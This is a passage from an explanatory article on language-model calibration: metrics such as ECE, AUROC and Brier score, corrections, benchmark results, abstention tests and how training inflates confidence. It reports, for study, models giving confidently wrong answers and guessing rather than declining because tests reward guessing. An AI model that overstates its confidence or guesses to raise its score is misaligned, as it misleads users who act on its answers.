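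AUROC depends only on which answer in each pair has the higher confidence, so it does not change if a correction preserves the order of the confidence figures and any ties. *Prefix-Safe Bayesian Belief Tracking for LLM Reasoning Reliability* (2026) gives the formal proof. The correction also gives an operator no new way to divide the answers. A threshold of 0.90 on the old scale lets through the same five answers as a threshold of 0.75 on the new one.

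*Safety-Flag* (Hu, 2026) shows the same result at a larger scale. Six open models judged whether about 1,400 pieces of text were harmful, and all six were overconfident. Rescaling each model's confidence with a single temperature reduced ECE by a factor of 2.8 to 6.0. It did not change the models' decisions or the benefit of sending the least confident half of those decisions to a person.

Temperature scaling can change AUROC, for better or worse, when questions have more than two options, because it can change how the questions rank by confidence. Suppose a model gives its top answer 65 percent on one question, with 35 other options at 1 percent each, and 60 percent on another, where one other option has the remaining 40 percent. A temperature of 2 lowers the first figure to 19 percent and the second to 55 percent, which reverses their order. The order cannot change when every question has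 two options, or when the operator rescales a single confidence figure for each answer.

Other corrections follow the same plan with more freedom:

- Platt scaling multiplies the logit by one fitted number and adds another, so it can also remove a constant bias.
- Histogram binning replaces each figure with the accuracy of its bin, as an office does when it relabels a program's readings from its own records.
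- Isotonic regression also uses bins, but lets the data decide where they begin and end, on condition that the corrected figure never falls as the original rises.

The last two can correct different confidence figures to the same value. This creates ties, which can change AUROC. With a single bin, they give every answer the same confidence, like the system that always reports 0.70. More flexible methods also need more labelled data. Matrix scaling, which fits a separate number for every pair of categories, raised the ECE of the 110-layer network from 16.5 to 25.5 percent because it had too few training examples.

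Labelled data can be used to correct almost any confidence scale, so a low ECE after correction is weak evidence that the original confidence scores were good. *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (2026) applied four kinds of correction to a range of confidence methods, and nearly all the methods ended up with a low ECE, including some that had originally given wrong answers higher confidence than right ones. After correction, only AUROC separated the good methods from the bad.

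### How the scores can mislead

The choice of bins can change the result. In the comparison of three confidence figures, using 10 bins instead of 15 cut the probe's ECE by about a third. The probe's ECE was clearly worse than that of stated confidence with 15 bins, but nearly equal to it with 10. Wide bins can also hide errors completely. Suppose a system is right on 99 percent of the answers it gives at 0.91 confidence and on 91 percent of an equal number at 0.99. With one bin from 0.90 to 1, mean confidence and accuracy are both 0.95, so ECE is 0. With a boundary at 0.95, ECE is 0.08. The common alternative to bins of equal width is bins that hold equal numbers of answers, which are narrower where the confidence figures cluster. In Hu's tests, both kinds gave nearly the same ECE for every model.

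Small samples push ECE upwards, because it counts bad luck in either direction as error. A perfectly calibrated system that gives ten answers at 0.80 confidence has only a 30 percent chance of getting exactly eight right. Over many such tests its average ECE would be about 0.10, the same as that of the overconfident system in the example. The average falls to about 0.03 with 100 answers and 0.01 with 1,000. Splitting the answers into more bins makes the problem worse, since each bin holds fewer of them. (Confirming a very low error rate takes far larger samples.)

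An average can also hide a group of dangerously overconfident answers. Suppose a system gives 900 answers at 0.70 confidence, of which 630 are right, and 100 answers at 0.99, of which 90 are right. Its ECE is 0.009, which looks excellent, but an operator who accepts only answers at 0.99 will see ten times as many errors as that confidence implies. The maximum calibration error, 0.09, would reveal this, though with real data the largest gap often comes from a bin with very few answers. Checking the accuracy and the number of answers in the top bin directly is safer.

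A model's overall ECE can also differ widely from its ECE on particular kinds of case. In Hu's study, Llama-3.1-8B had an ECE of 0.37 overall, but 0.03 on harmful texts and 0.73 on harmless ones, most of which it wrongly flagged as harmful. In *Confidence Is Not a Promise*, the system Jev had an ECE in one language of 0.020 overall, 0.039 in the median category of request and 0.077 in the worst. Some of that rise probably comes from small samples, because a category needed only 30 items to be included.

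Finally, errors in the answer key make a system look worse than it is. If the one answer marked wrong at 0.95 confidence in the example was actually right, accuracy is 0.80, ECE is 0.05 instead of 0.10, the Brier score is 0.12 instead of 0.21, and AUROC is 0.81 instead of 0.62. Automatic graders also mark correct answers wrong. When people checked 200 automatic grades in the study of the Qwen2.5 models, they disagreed with five, all correct mathematics answers that the grader had rejected because of their formatting.

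Five grading mistakes in 200 hardly matter for a system that is right 28 percent of the time, but they would matter for a nearly perfect one. Suppose a system is right on 990 of 1,000 answers and reports 0.99 confidence in each. If the grader rejects 2 percent of the right answers, the recorded error rate is about 3 percent instead of 1 percent. The system then looks overconfident even though it is perfectly calibrated, and about two thirds of its recorded errors are the grader's mistakes.

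### Estimating calibration error without bins

Several recent methods avoid bins. Smooth ECE averages outcomes over nearby confidence figures and uses the data to determine how near they must be. *The ACUTE Protocol* (2026) describes it as more precise than ordinary ECE but subject to the same main drawbacks. Smooth ECE still can't penalize a system for reporting 0.70 every time. *Bandwidth Selection in Kernel Density Estimation for Model Calibration* (2026) describes smoothing methods as highly sensitive to how widely they average, so they can replace an arbitrary choice of bins with an arbitrary choice of averaging width.

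No method can measure the gap accurately in every case. A system might be right whenever it reports 0.7001 and wrong whenever it reports 0.7002, and a test in which no figure appears twice cannot detect such a pattern. *A Ranking Approach for Measuring Calibration* (Chatterjee and Barber, 2026) gives the limit for the squared version of ECE. If a system's figures cover a range around 0.5, every estimator has some patterns of outcomes for which the estimator's average result is wrong by about 0.125 or more, however large the sample.

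Chatterjee and Barber propose a measure called rankECE that works well when accuracy changes gradually with confidence, as it usually does in real systems. It sorts the answers by confidence, subtracts each answer's confidence from its outcome (1 if right, 0 if wrong), multiplies that difference by the next answer's, and averages the products. For two neighbours at 0.95, the product is 0.0025 if both are right, −0.0475 if one is right and one wrong, and 0.9025 if both are wrong. If the system is right 95 percent of the time, these average out to exactly zero, because whether one answer is right is independent of whether its neighbour is. If the system is overconfident, pairs of errors are too common and the average is positive.

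On average, rankECE never exceeds the true squared error, and the shortfall shrinks in proportion as the sample grows if accuracy changes gradually. The basic version assumes that no two answers have the same confidence. This is untrue of stated confidence, but the paper includes an extension for ties.

In *V-ECE*, Berta, Braun and colleagues (2026) fit a correction on four fifths of the answers and use it on the remaining fifth only to decide whether each confidence figure is too high or too low. They record confidence minus outcome if the correction indicates the figure is too high, and outcome minus confidence if it indicates the figure is too low. They repeat this for each fifth and average the results. Luck can't systematically inflate the estimate, because each correction is tested on outcomes that weren't used to fit it. The method can also report overconfidence and underconfidence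 separately.

Berta and colleagues compared estimators of calibration error using the predictions of 176 real two-option classifiers. They generated artificial outcomes with known probabilities, so they knew each true calibration error. Most methods that fit and score on the same answers overestimated the usual, unsquared error in 69 to 98 percent of trials, while versions of V-ECE did so in 13 to 34 percent. Even so, ordinary ECE with 15 bins of equal size was statistically tied with the default V-ECE in how accurately it estimated that error. The ranking may not carry over to language models, because the classifiers worked on tables of data rather than text and many were already well calibrated.

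When answers are simply right or wrong and the sample is large, there is little reason to abandon ECE with equal-sized bins. V-ECE is still a useful check because it tends to underestimate the error, with a median estimate of 84 percent of the true value, while ECE tends to overestimate it. If ordinary ECE gives 0.05 and V-ECE gives 0.01, much of the apparent miscalibration may be noise, and the operator needs more labelled answers before correcting anything.

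## What recent models score

Claude Sonnet 4, which Anthropic released in May 2025, was 4 percentage points underconfident on one set of questions and 44 points overconfident on another. Differences this large are common in recent results, so a score is of little use without knowing which questions the model was asked.

### Hard questions and easy questions

Both figures for Claude Sonnet 4 come from Michael and colleagues, who registered their analysis plan before running the study. The 4-point figure comes from LifeEval, their age-at-death test. Its advantage over ordinary question sets is that the researchers control the difficulty by setting the margin at 1, 5, 10 or 20 years. Even the best possible guesses would succeed only 56.8 percent of the time on average.

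The models were overconfident at the one-year margin and underconfident at 20 years. Psychologists found the same "hard-easy effect" in people in the 1970s. It appears whenever confidence changes less than accuracy does as questions get harder.

The averages for all eleven models combine two groups that differed greatly in calibration. Five were reasoning models, trained to work through a problem at length before answering, and six were ordinary chat models. The two groups guessed about equally well, with average scores of 54.2 percent for the reasoning models and 52.8 percent for the chat models, but the chat models were overconfident. Their mean confidence was 66.5 percent, compared with 53.5 percent for the reasoning models, and their expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.150, compared with 0.037. Claude Haiku 3, a small chat model from 2024, stated about 80 percent confidence on average,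 and its confidence hardly changed as the questions became harder.

Some reasoning models may have memorized the official life tables that LifeEval is based on. An automated judge found strong signs of this in about 71 percent of the answers from Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1 and in half of those from OpenAI's o3, the three models with the lowest ECE. But memorization can't fully explain the difference in ECE between reasoning and chat models. Claude Sonnet 3.7 showed such signs in one answer out of 751, and its ECE of 0.040 was still less than half that of the best chat model.

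The chat models gave a multiple of 5 percent in 91.4 percent of their confidence reports, and four of the six did so every time. The reasoning models did so in 61.1 percent of theirs. Gemini 2.5 Pro did so in 18 percent, close to the fifth expected from a model that used every whole percentage equally often. Models that round can still be well calibrated, as Claude Sonnet 3.7 was despite rounding nine times in ten.

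The other five question sets show how much "hard" depends on the model. The table compares OpenAI's chat model GPT-4o with o3.

| Questions | GPT-4o: confidence | GPT-4o: accuracy | o3: confidence | o3: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Law-school logic puzzles | 86% | 36% | 82% | 97% |
| Judging whether a given answer is right | 76% | 52% | 54% | 52% |
| LifeEval | 60% | 55% | 54% | 54% |
| True-or-false trivia | 93% | 85% | 83% | 86% |
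| School science | 92% | 97% | 83% | 98% |
| Reading comprehension | 79% | 93% | 76% | 98% |

On the logic puzzles the two models stated nearly the same confidence, but GPT-4o solved about a third of them and o3 nearly all. GPT-4o was therefore 50 points overconfident and o3 was 15 points underconfident. (In the second row accuracy is the same for every model, because the researchers supplied the answers and made about half of them wrong. This is the set on which Claude Sonnet 4 was 44 points overconfident.)

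The logic result covers only 86 of the original 230 puzzles because the researchers kept only those that all eleven models had answered in a usable format. This selection may have changed the mix of difficulty.

### Fifteen models on one private test

ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Bench*, tested newer models on 200 four-option questions that they have kept private, so that no model could have seen them in training. A quarter of the questions are spatial puzzles and a quarter are calculations in which one slip leads to a plausible wrong answer. Another quarter ask for a particular word from a well-known book. The rest ask for facts that a model has no way to know, such as the colour of a certain kiosk in Madrid on a certain day. Each of the 15 models answered every question three times, giving a letter and a probability from 0 to 100. One volunteer did the same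 test once, with internet access and a minute for each question.

The table shows six of the models and the volunteer. The last column, which is not in the study, shows the Brier score each would have had by always giving their overall accuracy as their confidence. It equals accuracy × (1 − accuracy), the uncertainty term from the previous section.

| | Accuracy | ECE | Brier score | Brier score with constant confidence |
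|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 0.069 | 0.103 | 0.182 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 82.7% | 0.086 | 0.103 | 0.143 |
| Human volunteer | 70.5% | 0.053 | 0.105 | 0.208 |
| GPT-5 (standard reasoning) | 76.6% | 0.067 | 0.117 | 0.179 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 69.0% | 0.096 | 0.145 | 0.214 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 69.4% | 0.198 | 0.213 | 0.212 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 55.3% | 0.344 | 0.367 | 0.247 |

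The researchers' main finding is that the most accurate model, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, is not the best calibrated. Their evidence for this is weak. They rank Claude Opus 4.6 first by Brier score, but both models' scores round to 0.103, and each model's score varied between runs by more than the unrounded difference between the two.

The last column gives better evidence. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview would have scored 0.143 with constant confidence, and its stated confidence improved that by 0.040. For Claude Opus 4.6, the improvement was 0.079, about twice as much. Gemini matched Claude's score mainly by getting more questions right.

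The contrast is sharper between Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, whose accuracy was within half a point of each other. Sonnet's stated confidence gave it a Brier score about a third lower than constant confidence would have. Gemini 2.5 Pro would have scored just as well with a confidence of 69 for every answer, and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite would have scored much better with a constant figure than with the ones it gave.

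ffrench-Constant and colleagues also report that five of the models did worse than a "calibrated-random" baseline of 0.1875. That baseline is the score of someone who guesses blindly and says 25 percent each time, and it is an odd standard for a model that knows some of the answers. A model that was right half the time and always said 50 percent would be perfectly calibrated and would still fail it, with a score of 0.25. Two of the five, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, did beat the constant-confidence score for their own accuracy.

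Larger models tended to be better calibrated than smaller ones of the same generation. More reasoning helped up to a point. GPT-5's Brier score fell from 0.141 at the low reasoning setting to 0.117 at the standard setting, but was 0.121 at the high setting. Newer models were not always better. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite came last despite being one of Google's most recent models in the test.

On the questions about unknowable facts, the best models usually gave 25 percent confidence, which is the right figure for a blind guess among four options. They were right more often than that, so they were underconfident. Perhaps some of the options were easier to rule out than intended. The underconfidence is harmless either way, since an operator would still want to reject answers with 25 percent confidence.

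The test has only 50 questions of each kind, all written in English by one person. The comparison with people depends on a single volunteer, so it can't show that the best models are as well calibrated as people in general.

### Guessing or declining

All the models in those two studies had to give an answer or a probability. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) examines what a model does when it can answer "I don't know". The test was made by Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models. It consists of factual questions in six fields: business, law, health, software engineering, the humanities and social sciences, and science, engineering and mathematics. Models don't have to give a confidence figure, so the test measures abstention rather than calibration in the strict sense.

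Its main score, the index or net score, rewards right answers, penalizes wrong ones and ignores refusals:

Index = 100 × (right − wrong) / all questions

A score of 0 means as many wrong answers as right ones. A second score, the "hallucination rate", covers only the questions the model did not get right:

Hallucination rate = wrong / (wrong + partly right + declined)

The hallucination rate differs from the share of a model's answers that are wrong. A model that answers 99 out of 100 questions correctly and guesses wrongly on the last has a hallucination rate of 100 percent, although only 1 percent of its answers are wrong.

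Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* (2026), the version launched in October 2026, puts Google's Gemini 4 Carbon first on the index with 54. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 is third with 46, but it is the most accurate model, with 68 percent of all questions right. From those figures one can work out how often each model's answers are wrong:

1. Claude Fable 5.1 gets 68 questions in 100 right and has an index of 46, so it gets 68 − 46 = 22 wrong.
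2. It therefore answers 90 questions, of which 22, or 24 percent, are wrong.
3. Gemini 4 Carbon has a hallucination rate of 11 percent. If it gets r questions in 100 right, it gets 0.11 × (100 − r) wrong, and the difference between the two has to be 54.
4. This gives about 59 right and 5 wrong, so about 7 percent of its answers are wrong.

| Per 100 questions (rounded) | Right | Wrong | Declined or partly right | Hallucination rate | Share of answers wrong |
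|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 68 | 22 | 10 | 69% | 24% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 59 | 5 | 37 | 11% | 7% |

Claude Fable 5.1 seems to guess at most of the questions it can't answer, while Gemini 4 Carbon declines most of them. A user of Claude Fable 5.1 gets 9 more right answers than a user of Gemini 4 Carbon, but also 17 more wrong ones. A student who will check every answer anyway might accept that, but someone who acts on the answers without checking them probably shouldn't.

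The index's scoring favors one side of this choice, because one right answer cancels one wrong one. Guessing therefore raises a model's expected score whenever the guess is more than 50 percent likely to be right. If each wrong answer cancelled five right ones instead, Gemini 4 Carbon would score about 36 and Claude Fable 5.1 about −42.

A model can also achieve a low hallucination rate by declining to answer nearly every question. On the September 2026 board for the original version, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience*, a very small model, MiniCPM5-1B, had the lowest rate, at 1 percent. On the October board, Google's Gemini 4 Argon has the lowest rate, at 4 percent. It is not among the top three on the index, so it answered at most about half of the questions correctly.

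Models have improved quickly on this test. When Artificial Analysis launched it in November 2025, Claude 4.1 Opus led with an index of 4.8 and only two other models scored above zero. By September 2026, GPT-6 Astra led the same version with 44. Scores from October are not comparable with these, because the new version leaves out questions that had become too easy.

Memorization probably doesn't explain the improvement, because 86 models scored on average 0.2 points lower on the questions Artificial Analysis publishes than on those it keeps private. One remaining weakness is that a language model wrote the questions from academic and industry sources, so any mistake it made in an answer key would count against a model that answered correctly.

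The board can't show how well a model chooses which questions to decline. Gemini 4 Carbon declined 37 questions, and its results on the board would be the same whether it would have answered few or many of them correctly.

### Questions that have no answer

Questions that nobody could answer are a harder test of abstention, because any answer is a mistake. AbstentionBench (Kirichenko et al., 2025) covers a range of such questions. According to ffrench-Constant and colleagues, its results showed that extra training in reasoning can make a model worse at declining to answer and lead it to give confident false answers.

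This seems to conflict with the other results, in which reasoning models had much better calibrated confidence on LifeEval and GPT-5 did better with more than minimal reasoning. The tests' different requirements may explain this. LifeEval and ConfidenceBench require the model to give a probability, so the prompt signals that the answer might be wrong. In a test of abstention, the model has to detect a problem with the question without that signal and then decline to answer. A model trained with rewards for reaching an answer could be good at rating its answers and bad at withholding them. This explanation is a guess, since the tests also used different models.

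Good confidence figures on answerable questions are no evidence that a model will decline unanswerable ones, so an operator needs to test the two abilities separately.

### Agents that rate their own work

An agent may take dozens of steps to finish a task, so it has more to judge than a single answer. Rabanser and colleagues at Princeton University had each of the 15 models attempt every task in two sets five times. In τ-bench, the agent talks to a simulated airline customer and changes bookings in a database, and it succeeds only if the final database is exactly right. GAIA has 165 questions that require web browsing, working with files and several steps of reasoning. After each attempt, the researchers gave the model the full record of its actions and had it rate its confidence from 0 to 100.

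Princeton publishes a results page for each model, including *Claude 3 Haiku on τ-bench (airline, clean)*, *GPT-5.2 on τ-bench (airline, clean)* and *GPT-5.5 on τ-bench (airline, clean)*. The last column again gives the Brier score for constant confidence.

| Model on τ-bench | Released | Success rate | ECE | AUROC | Brier score | Brier score with constant confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
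| Claude 3 Haiku | March 2024 | 20.5% | 0.67 | 0.41 | 0.620 | 0.163 |
| GPT-5.2 | December 2025 | 60.3% | 0.27 | 0.57 | 0.305 | 0.239 |
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | 79.5% | 0.11 | 0.72 | 0.156 | 0.163 |

Calibration improved greatly across these three models, but better self-assessment may explain little of the improvement. If a model is overconfident at every confidence level, its mean confidence equals its accuracy plus its ECE. That would put mean confidence at about 88 percent for Claude 3 Haiku and GPT-5.2, and 91 percent for GPT-5.5. On this reading, mean confidence stayed near 90 percent while accuracy rose towards it.

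Discrimination (the AUROC column) did improve, from roughly chance to 0.72. Claude 3 Haiku's 0.41 may not mean it did worse than chance, because the study's formula gives no credit for ties. But even GPT-5.5's Brier score is barely better than it would be if the model had reported 80 percent confidence after every task.

These three models aren't representative of all 15. According to Rabanser and colleagues, Anthropic's recent models report confidence closer to their actual success rates than the other models do, and Claude Opus 4.7 was consistently underconfident on GAIA, which a rising success rate alone can't explain.

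On GAIA, calibration improved but discrimination did not. The researchers suggest that the open web contains difficulties an agent can't easily foresee, while in τ-bench the simulated customer's replies give the agent a hint about whether the task is going well.

The study is less consistent about τ-bench. In the main text, the researchers write that discrimination there has generally improved, but in the chart captions they write that all agents are severely overconfident and that, for most models, withholding the least confident attempts worked no better than withholding attempts at random. The only exceptions they name, Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.7, are modest.

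The small number of tasks may be part of the problem. The original airline set has 50 tasks, but an earlier check found errors in 24 of them, so the researchers used the other 26. Dropping the faulty tasks noticeably improved the models' measured calibration. GPT-5.5 failed about one attempt in five, equivalent to failing five or six tasks. Its AUROC therefore depends on very few distinct failures, and repeating each task five times adds less information than new tasks would.

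For each set of tasks, the study also used only one scaffold, the software that gives a model its tools and feeds back the results. A different scaffold could change both the success rate and the model's confidence.

### Why these results cannot be pooled

The three studies that collected confidence figures agree that models with similar accuracy can differ greatly in how useful their confidence is, and that reasoning models or larger ones tend to be better calibrated. On GAIA's harder levels, calibration became modestly worse on average, which is consistent with the hard-easy effect for overconfident models, though individual models varied a good deal.

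Claude Sonnet 4's ECE was 0.05 on Michael and colleagues' science questions, 0.33 on their logic puzzles, 0.45 when it judged given answers, and 0.17 on ConfidenceBench. Averaging these numbers would be a mistake, because the result would mostly reflect how many questions of each kind the researchers happened to include. The figures of 88 percent confidence and 79 percent accuracy for all eleven models have the same problem. More reading comprehension and fewer logic puzzles would have narrowed that gap or even reversed it.

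The confidence figures also measure different things. In LifeEval, models estimate how likely a guess is to fall within a range, and in ConfidenceBench, they estimate how likely one of four options is to be correct. The Princeton team's agents rated their confidence in a task after finishing it. AA-Omniscience has no confidence figures. Its penalty for wrong answers favours declining to answer when unsure, whereas a plain count of right answers would favour guessing.

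The studies cover different generations of models. The models in LifeEval date from 2024 and 2025, and the newest in the Princeton study came out in May 2026. Of these tests, only AA-Omniscience includes GPT-6 Astra, Claude Fable 5.1 and Gemini 4 Carbon. Its results give a fair idea of how often those models answer wrongly when they could have declined, but they don't measure the models' stated confidence.

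## Why training produces overconfidence and how it can reduce it

Language models tend to be fairly well calibrated after pretraining, the first stage of their training, and much of their overconfidence appears later. In pretraining, a model learns to predict the next token across a huge body of text. The resulting base model can continue any text but isn't yet a useful assistant. Post-training turns it into one, mostly by rewarding answers that people prefer or that a program can verify.

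### Why pretraining favours calibrated probabilities

Pretraining uses log loss, so the penalty at each step is −ln of the probability the model gave to the token that came next. Suppose that after a certain phrase the training text continues with "Canberra" 70 percent of the time and "Melbourne" 30 percent of the time. If the model gives them 90 and 10 percent, its average penalty is 0.76. At 50 and 50 the penalty is 0.69, and at 70 and 30 it is 0.61, which is the minimum. Log loss is a proper scoring rule, so the average penalty is always lowest when the model's probabilities match the frequencies in the text.

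The technical paper behind OpenAI's post on hallucination extends this to whole texts. If the texts to which a model gives more than some fixed probability have a total probability of 80 percent but make up only 70 percent of the training data, scaling their probabilities down slightly and the rest up would lower the loss, at an initial rate equal to the gap, 0.10. Training keeps adjusting the model as long as small changes lower the loss, so such a gap should shrink to almost nothing if the model is flexible enough to correct it. The argument covers only one probability cut-off, so it doesn't guarantee a low expected calibration error (ECE).

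These probabilities describe how likely a piece of text is, and text is sometimes false. A perfectly calibrated base model will therefore give a high probability to a misconception that is common enough in its training data.

Calibration doesn't prevent made-up facts either. A calibrated model that has never seen a person's birthday gives each date a probability of about 1 in 365. If it then states a date, it will almost certainly be wrong, and the sentence will look the same as a true one. The paper proves that such errors are hard for a base model to avoid. If 20 percent of the birthdays in the training data appear exactly once, a base model should get at least 20 percent of birthdays wrong. This lower bound loosens as calibration gets worse, so a base model that made no such errors would have to be miscalibrated. Developers can build a system that answers a fixed list of questions and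 otherwise replies "I don't know", but pretraining alone doesn't produce one.

### What tuning on human preferences changes

In preference tuning, people compare pairs of answers, a second model learns to predict which they would prefer, and the language model learns to produce answers that this reward model scores highly. Training no longer rewards the language model for matching frequencies. If "Canberra" scores slightly higher than "Melbourne", the model gets the most reward by writing "Canberra" every time, so the probability of "Canberra" moves from 70 percent towards 100.

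The best-known early evidence came from GPT-4 in 2023. OpenAI compared the probabilities the model gave to answers on multiple-choice questions with how often those answers were right. The two matched closely before reinforcement learning (training by reward) and less closely afterwards.

Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, tested whether the tuning itself or the accompanying chat format causes this. They chose six open models with both base and tuned versions available, and ran the tuned versions with and without the chat format. The questions came from MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects. The table averages the results over the six models. The ECE here covers the probabilities of all four options, so it isn't comparable with ECE figures for the chosen answer alone.

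| | Accuracy | ECE | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base version | 68.1% | 0.062 | 0.153 |
| Tuned version, plain prompt | 71.8% | 0.193 | 0.217 |
| Tuned version, chat format | 72.9% | 0.220 | 0.232 |

Tuning caused most of the increase in expected calibration error (ECE), and the chat format added a little. Between the first row and the last, ECE rose from 0.057 to 0.109 for the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, and from 0.062 to 0.421 for the smallest Gemma 3. In all three model families, ECE rose less for the larger version.

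"Tuned" covers all the training between the two released versions, including training on example conversations, so the experiment doesn't show how much of the damage came from human preferences. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues cite two earlier explanations that involve preferences. Leng and colleagues (2025) found that reward models often favour confident-sounding answers whether or not they are right, which would teach the language model to sound sure. Xiao and colleagues (2025) found that preference tuning makes a model neglect alternative answers, as in the Canberra example.

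### More confidence in its own answers

Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues also found that the tuned models assigned more confidence to an answer when it appeared as their own reply than when it came from a user. The researchers showed each model a question and one of its four options, placed in either the model's turn or the user's, and asked how likely the option was to be correct. The two prompts were otherwise essentially the same.

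Averaged over the six models, confidence was higher for the "own" answer by 16 percentage points when the researchers used self-verification, 18 points when they asked for a percentage, and about 27 points when they asked for a phrase from "very low" to "very high". The paper's headline figure, up to 26 percent, seems to refer to this last average. For single models, the difference in worded confidence ranged from 2.5 points for the large Llama to 46 for the larger Qwen3.

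The researchers call this an ownership bias, but the models hadn't chosen most of these answers, because the researchers presented each of the four options in turn as the model's reply. The bias therefore seems to depend on where an answer appears in the conversation, and a model can show it without recognizing its own work.

That makes the effect easy to reduce. An operator can copy the model's answer into a new user message and ask for a confidence figure there. Depending on the method, this lowered average ECE by 10 to 26 points. Some of the gain probably comes from the model giving lower figures for every answer, which improves the calibration of any overconfident model without helping to sort right answers from wrong ones.

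### Where the inflation happens inside a model

Zhao, He and colleagues (2026), in *Wired for Overconfidence*, looked for the parts of a model that push its stated confidence up. They used two tuned models with about 3 billion parameters each, one from the Qwen family and one from the Llama family, and three sets of factual questions. The experiment ran as follows:

1. The model answered a question and then rated its confidence from 0 to 99.
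2. For each wrong answer, the researchers made a second version of the conversation with the true answer in its place and everything else unchanged.
3. In both versions they compared the model's raw scores for six high ratings, from 70 to 99, with its scores for six low ones, from 0 to 30.
4. They kept the cases in which the true answer sharply reduced the preference for high ratings. In these cases the model was surer of its error than of the truth.
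5. They traced which connections inside the model carried the difference.

A small set of components in the middle and late layers produced most of the preference for high ratings. In the Qwen model, these were mainly in layers 24 to 35, and eight of the top ten components for one set of questions also ranked in the top ten for each of the other sets. Keeping only 3,000 connections, fewer than 0.6 percent of the total, preserved most of the preference. Removing only those 3,000 eliminated 74 to 79 percent of it.

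The researchers then weakened the ten most important components while the model rated its confidence. On PopQA, a set of questions that are often about obscure facts, the best setting cut the Qwen model's ECE from 0.49 to 0.11 and the Llama model's from 0.57 to 0.02. They also checked a larger Qwen model, with 7 billion parameters, and its ECE fell from 0.65 to 0.07.

The Llama result is less impressive than its low ECE makes it look. Its Brier score at that setting was 0.161. A model that got a fifth of the questions right would score about the same by always reporting 20 percent confidence. A milder setting gave a higher ECE, 0.063, but a better Brier score, 0.146, so the strongest correction seems to have lost some information about which answers were right. The study also started from finished, tuned models, so it locates the inflation but doesn't show which stage of training caused it.

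### Why guessing pays on most tests

Preference tuning is only part of post-training. Developers also want their models to do well on published tests, and OpenAI's paper argues that most of these tests reward guessing.

Suppose a test gives 1 point for a right answer and 0 for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". If the model's best guess has a probability p of being right, guessing scores p on average. Even guessing someone's birthday at random, with a 1 in 365 chance of being right, scores higher on average than abstaining. A model that guesses whenever it is unsure will therefore outrank an otherwise identical model that admits it doesn't know. The researchers found that nine of ten popular tests graded answers only as right or wrong and gave no credit for abstaining. The tenth gave partial credit, but its grading scale might still rank "I don't know" below a passable answer with made-up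 details.

Their remedy is to choose a confidence threshold t, tell the model about it in the question, and deduct t/(1 − t) points for each wrong answer. "I don't know" still scores 0. The expected score for answering is then:

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

The expected score for answering is above zero when p(1 − t) > (1 − p)t, which simplifies to p > t. Answering therefore raises the expected score only if the chance of being right exceeds the threshold. At t = 0.9 the penalty is 0.9/0.1 = 9 points, so one error cancels nine right answers.

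| Chance of being right | t = 0 (no penalty) | t = 0.5 (penalty 1) | t = 0.75 (penalty 3) | t = 0.9 (penalty 9) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.50 |
| 80% | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.20 | −1.00 |
| 60% | 0.60 | 0.20 | −0.60 | −3.00 |
| 30% | 0.30 | −0.40 | −1.80 | −6.00 |

(The paper gives the penalty for t = 0.75 as 2, but its own formula gives 3.)

Several national exams have penalized wrong answers, and the AA-Omniscience index uses a penalty equivalent to t = 0.5. The paper adds that test designers should state the threshold openly, because a model can't match its caution to a penalty that isn't disclosed. It also recommends building the rule into the mainstream tests that developers already compete on, because a few special tests for hallucination won't outweigh all the others.

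The SimpleQA results described earlier show that a penalty for wrong answers can change which model scores higher. With no penalty, OpenAI's o4-mini, which hardly ever abstained, beats the more cautious gpt-5-thinking-mini by 24 points to 22 per 100 questions. But o4-mini gave 75 wrong answers and gpt-5-thinking-mini gave 26, so a penalty of 1 for each (t = 0.5) lowers their scores to −51 and −4. The more cautious model scores higher at any threshold above about 4 percent. Both scores at t = 0.5 are negative, however, so either model would have done better to decline every question. Neither model had been told of a penalty, and the paper argues that tests should state it.

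The rule has limits, some of which the paper acknowledges. The rule treats all errors as equally bad, and it suits single factual questions better than a long biography with one mistake. Web search doesn't remove the problem, because guessing can still improve a model's score whenever the search finds nothing.

A more serious objection is that models may not be able to tell their errors from truths, a doubt Yona and colleagues raised. The rule rewards a model for acting on its confidence, which helps only if that confidence tracks whether it is right. Suppose a model is 95 percent confident in every answer but right only 70 percent of the time. At t = 0.9, it would answer every question and lose two points per question on average. Repeated penalties during training might correct this, but changing how people score finished models wouldn't.

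The paper also infers from incentives, not from an experiment, that tests affect training. The evidence from released models is mixed. According to OpenAI's *Introducing SimpleQA*, the early reasoning models o1-mini and o1-preview left questions unanswered more often than the chat models GPT-4o mini and GPT-4o. The later reasoning model o4-mini left only 1 percent of questions unanswered.

### Adding confidence to the reward

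Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, did run the experiment. Reasoning models usually learn from a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, which is the scoring that favours guessing. The researchers compared this with a reward that also depends on stated confidence:

Reward = y − (q − y)²

Here y is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong, and q is the model's stated confidence. The second term is the Brier penalty. A right answer scores 0.99 at 90 percent confidence and 0.75 at 50 percent. A wrong answer scores −0.81 at 90 percent and −0.01 at 10 percent.

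Each round of training has four steps:

1. The model writes several replies to the same question. Each contains its reasoning, an answer, a short analysis of how uncertain the answer is, and a confidence figure.
2. A program checks each answer and computes the reward.
3. The training algorithm compares each reward with the average for that question.
4. It makes replies with above-average rewards more likely and the others less likely.

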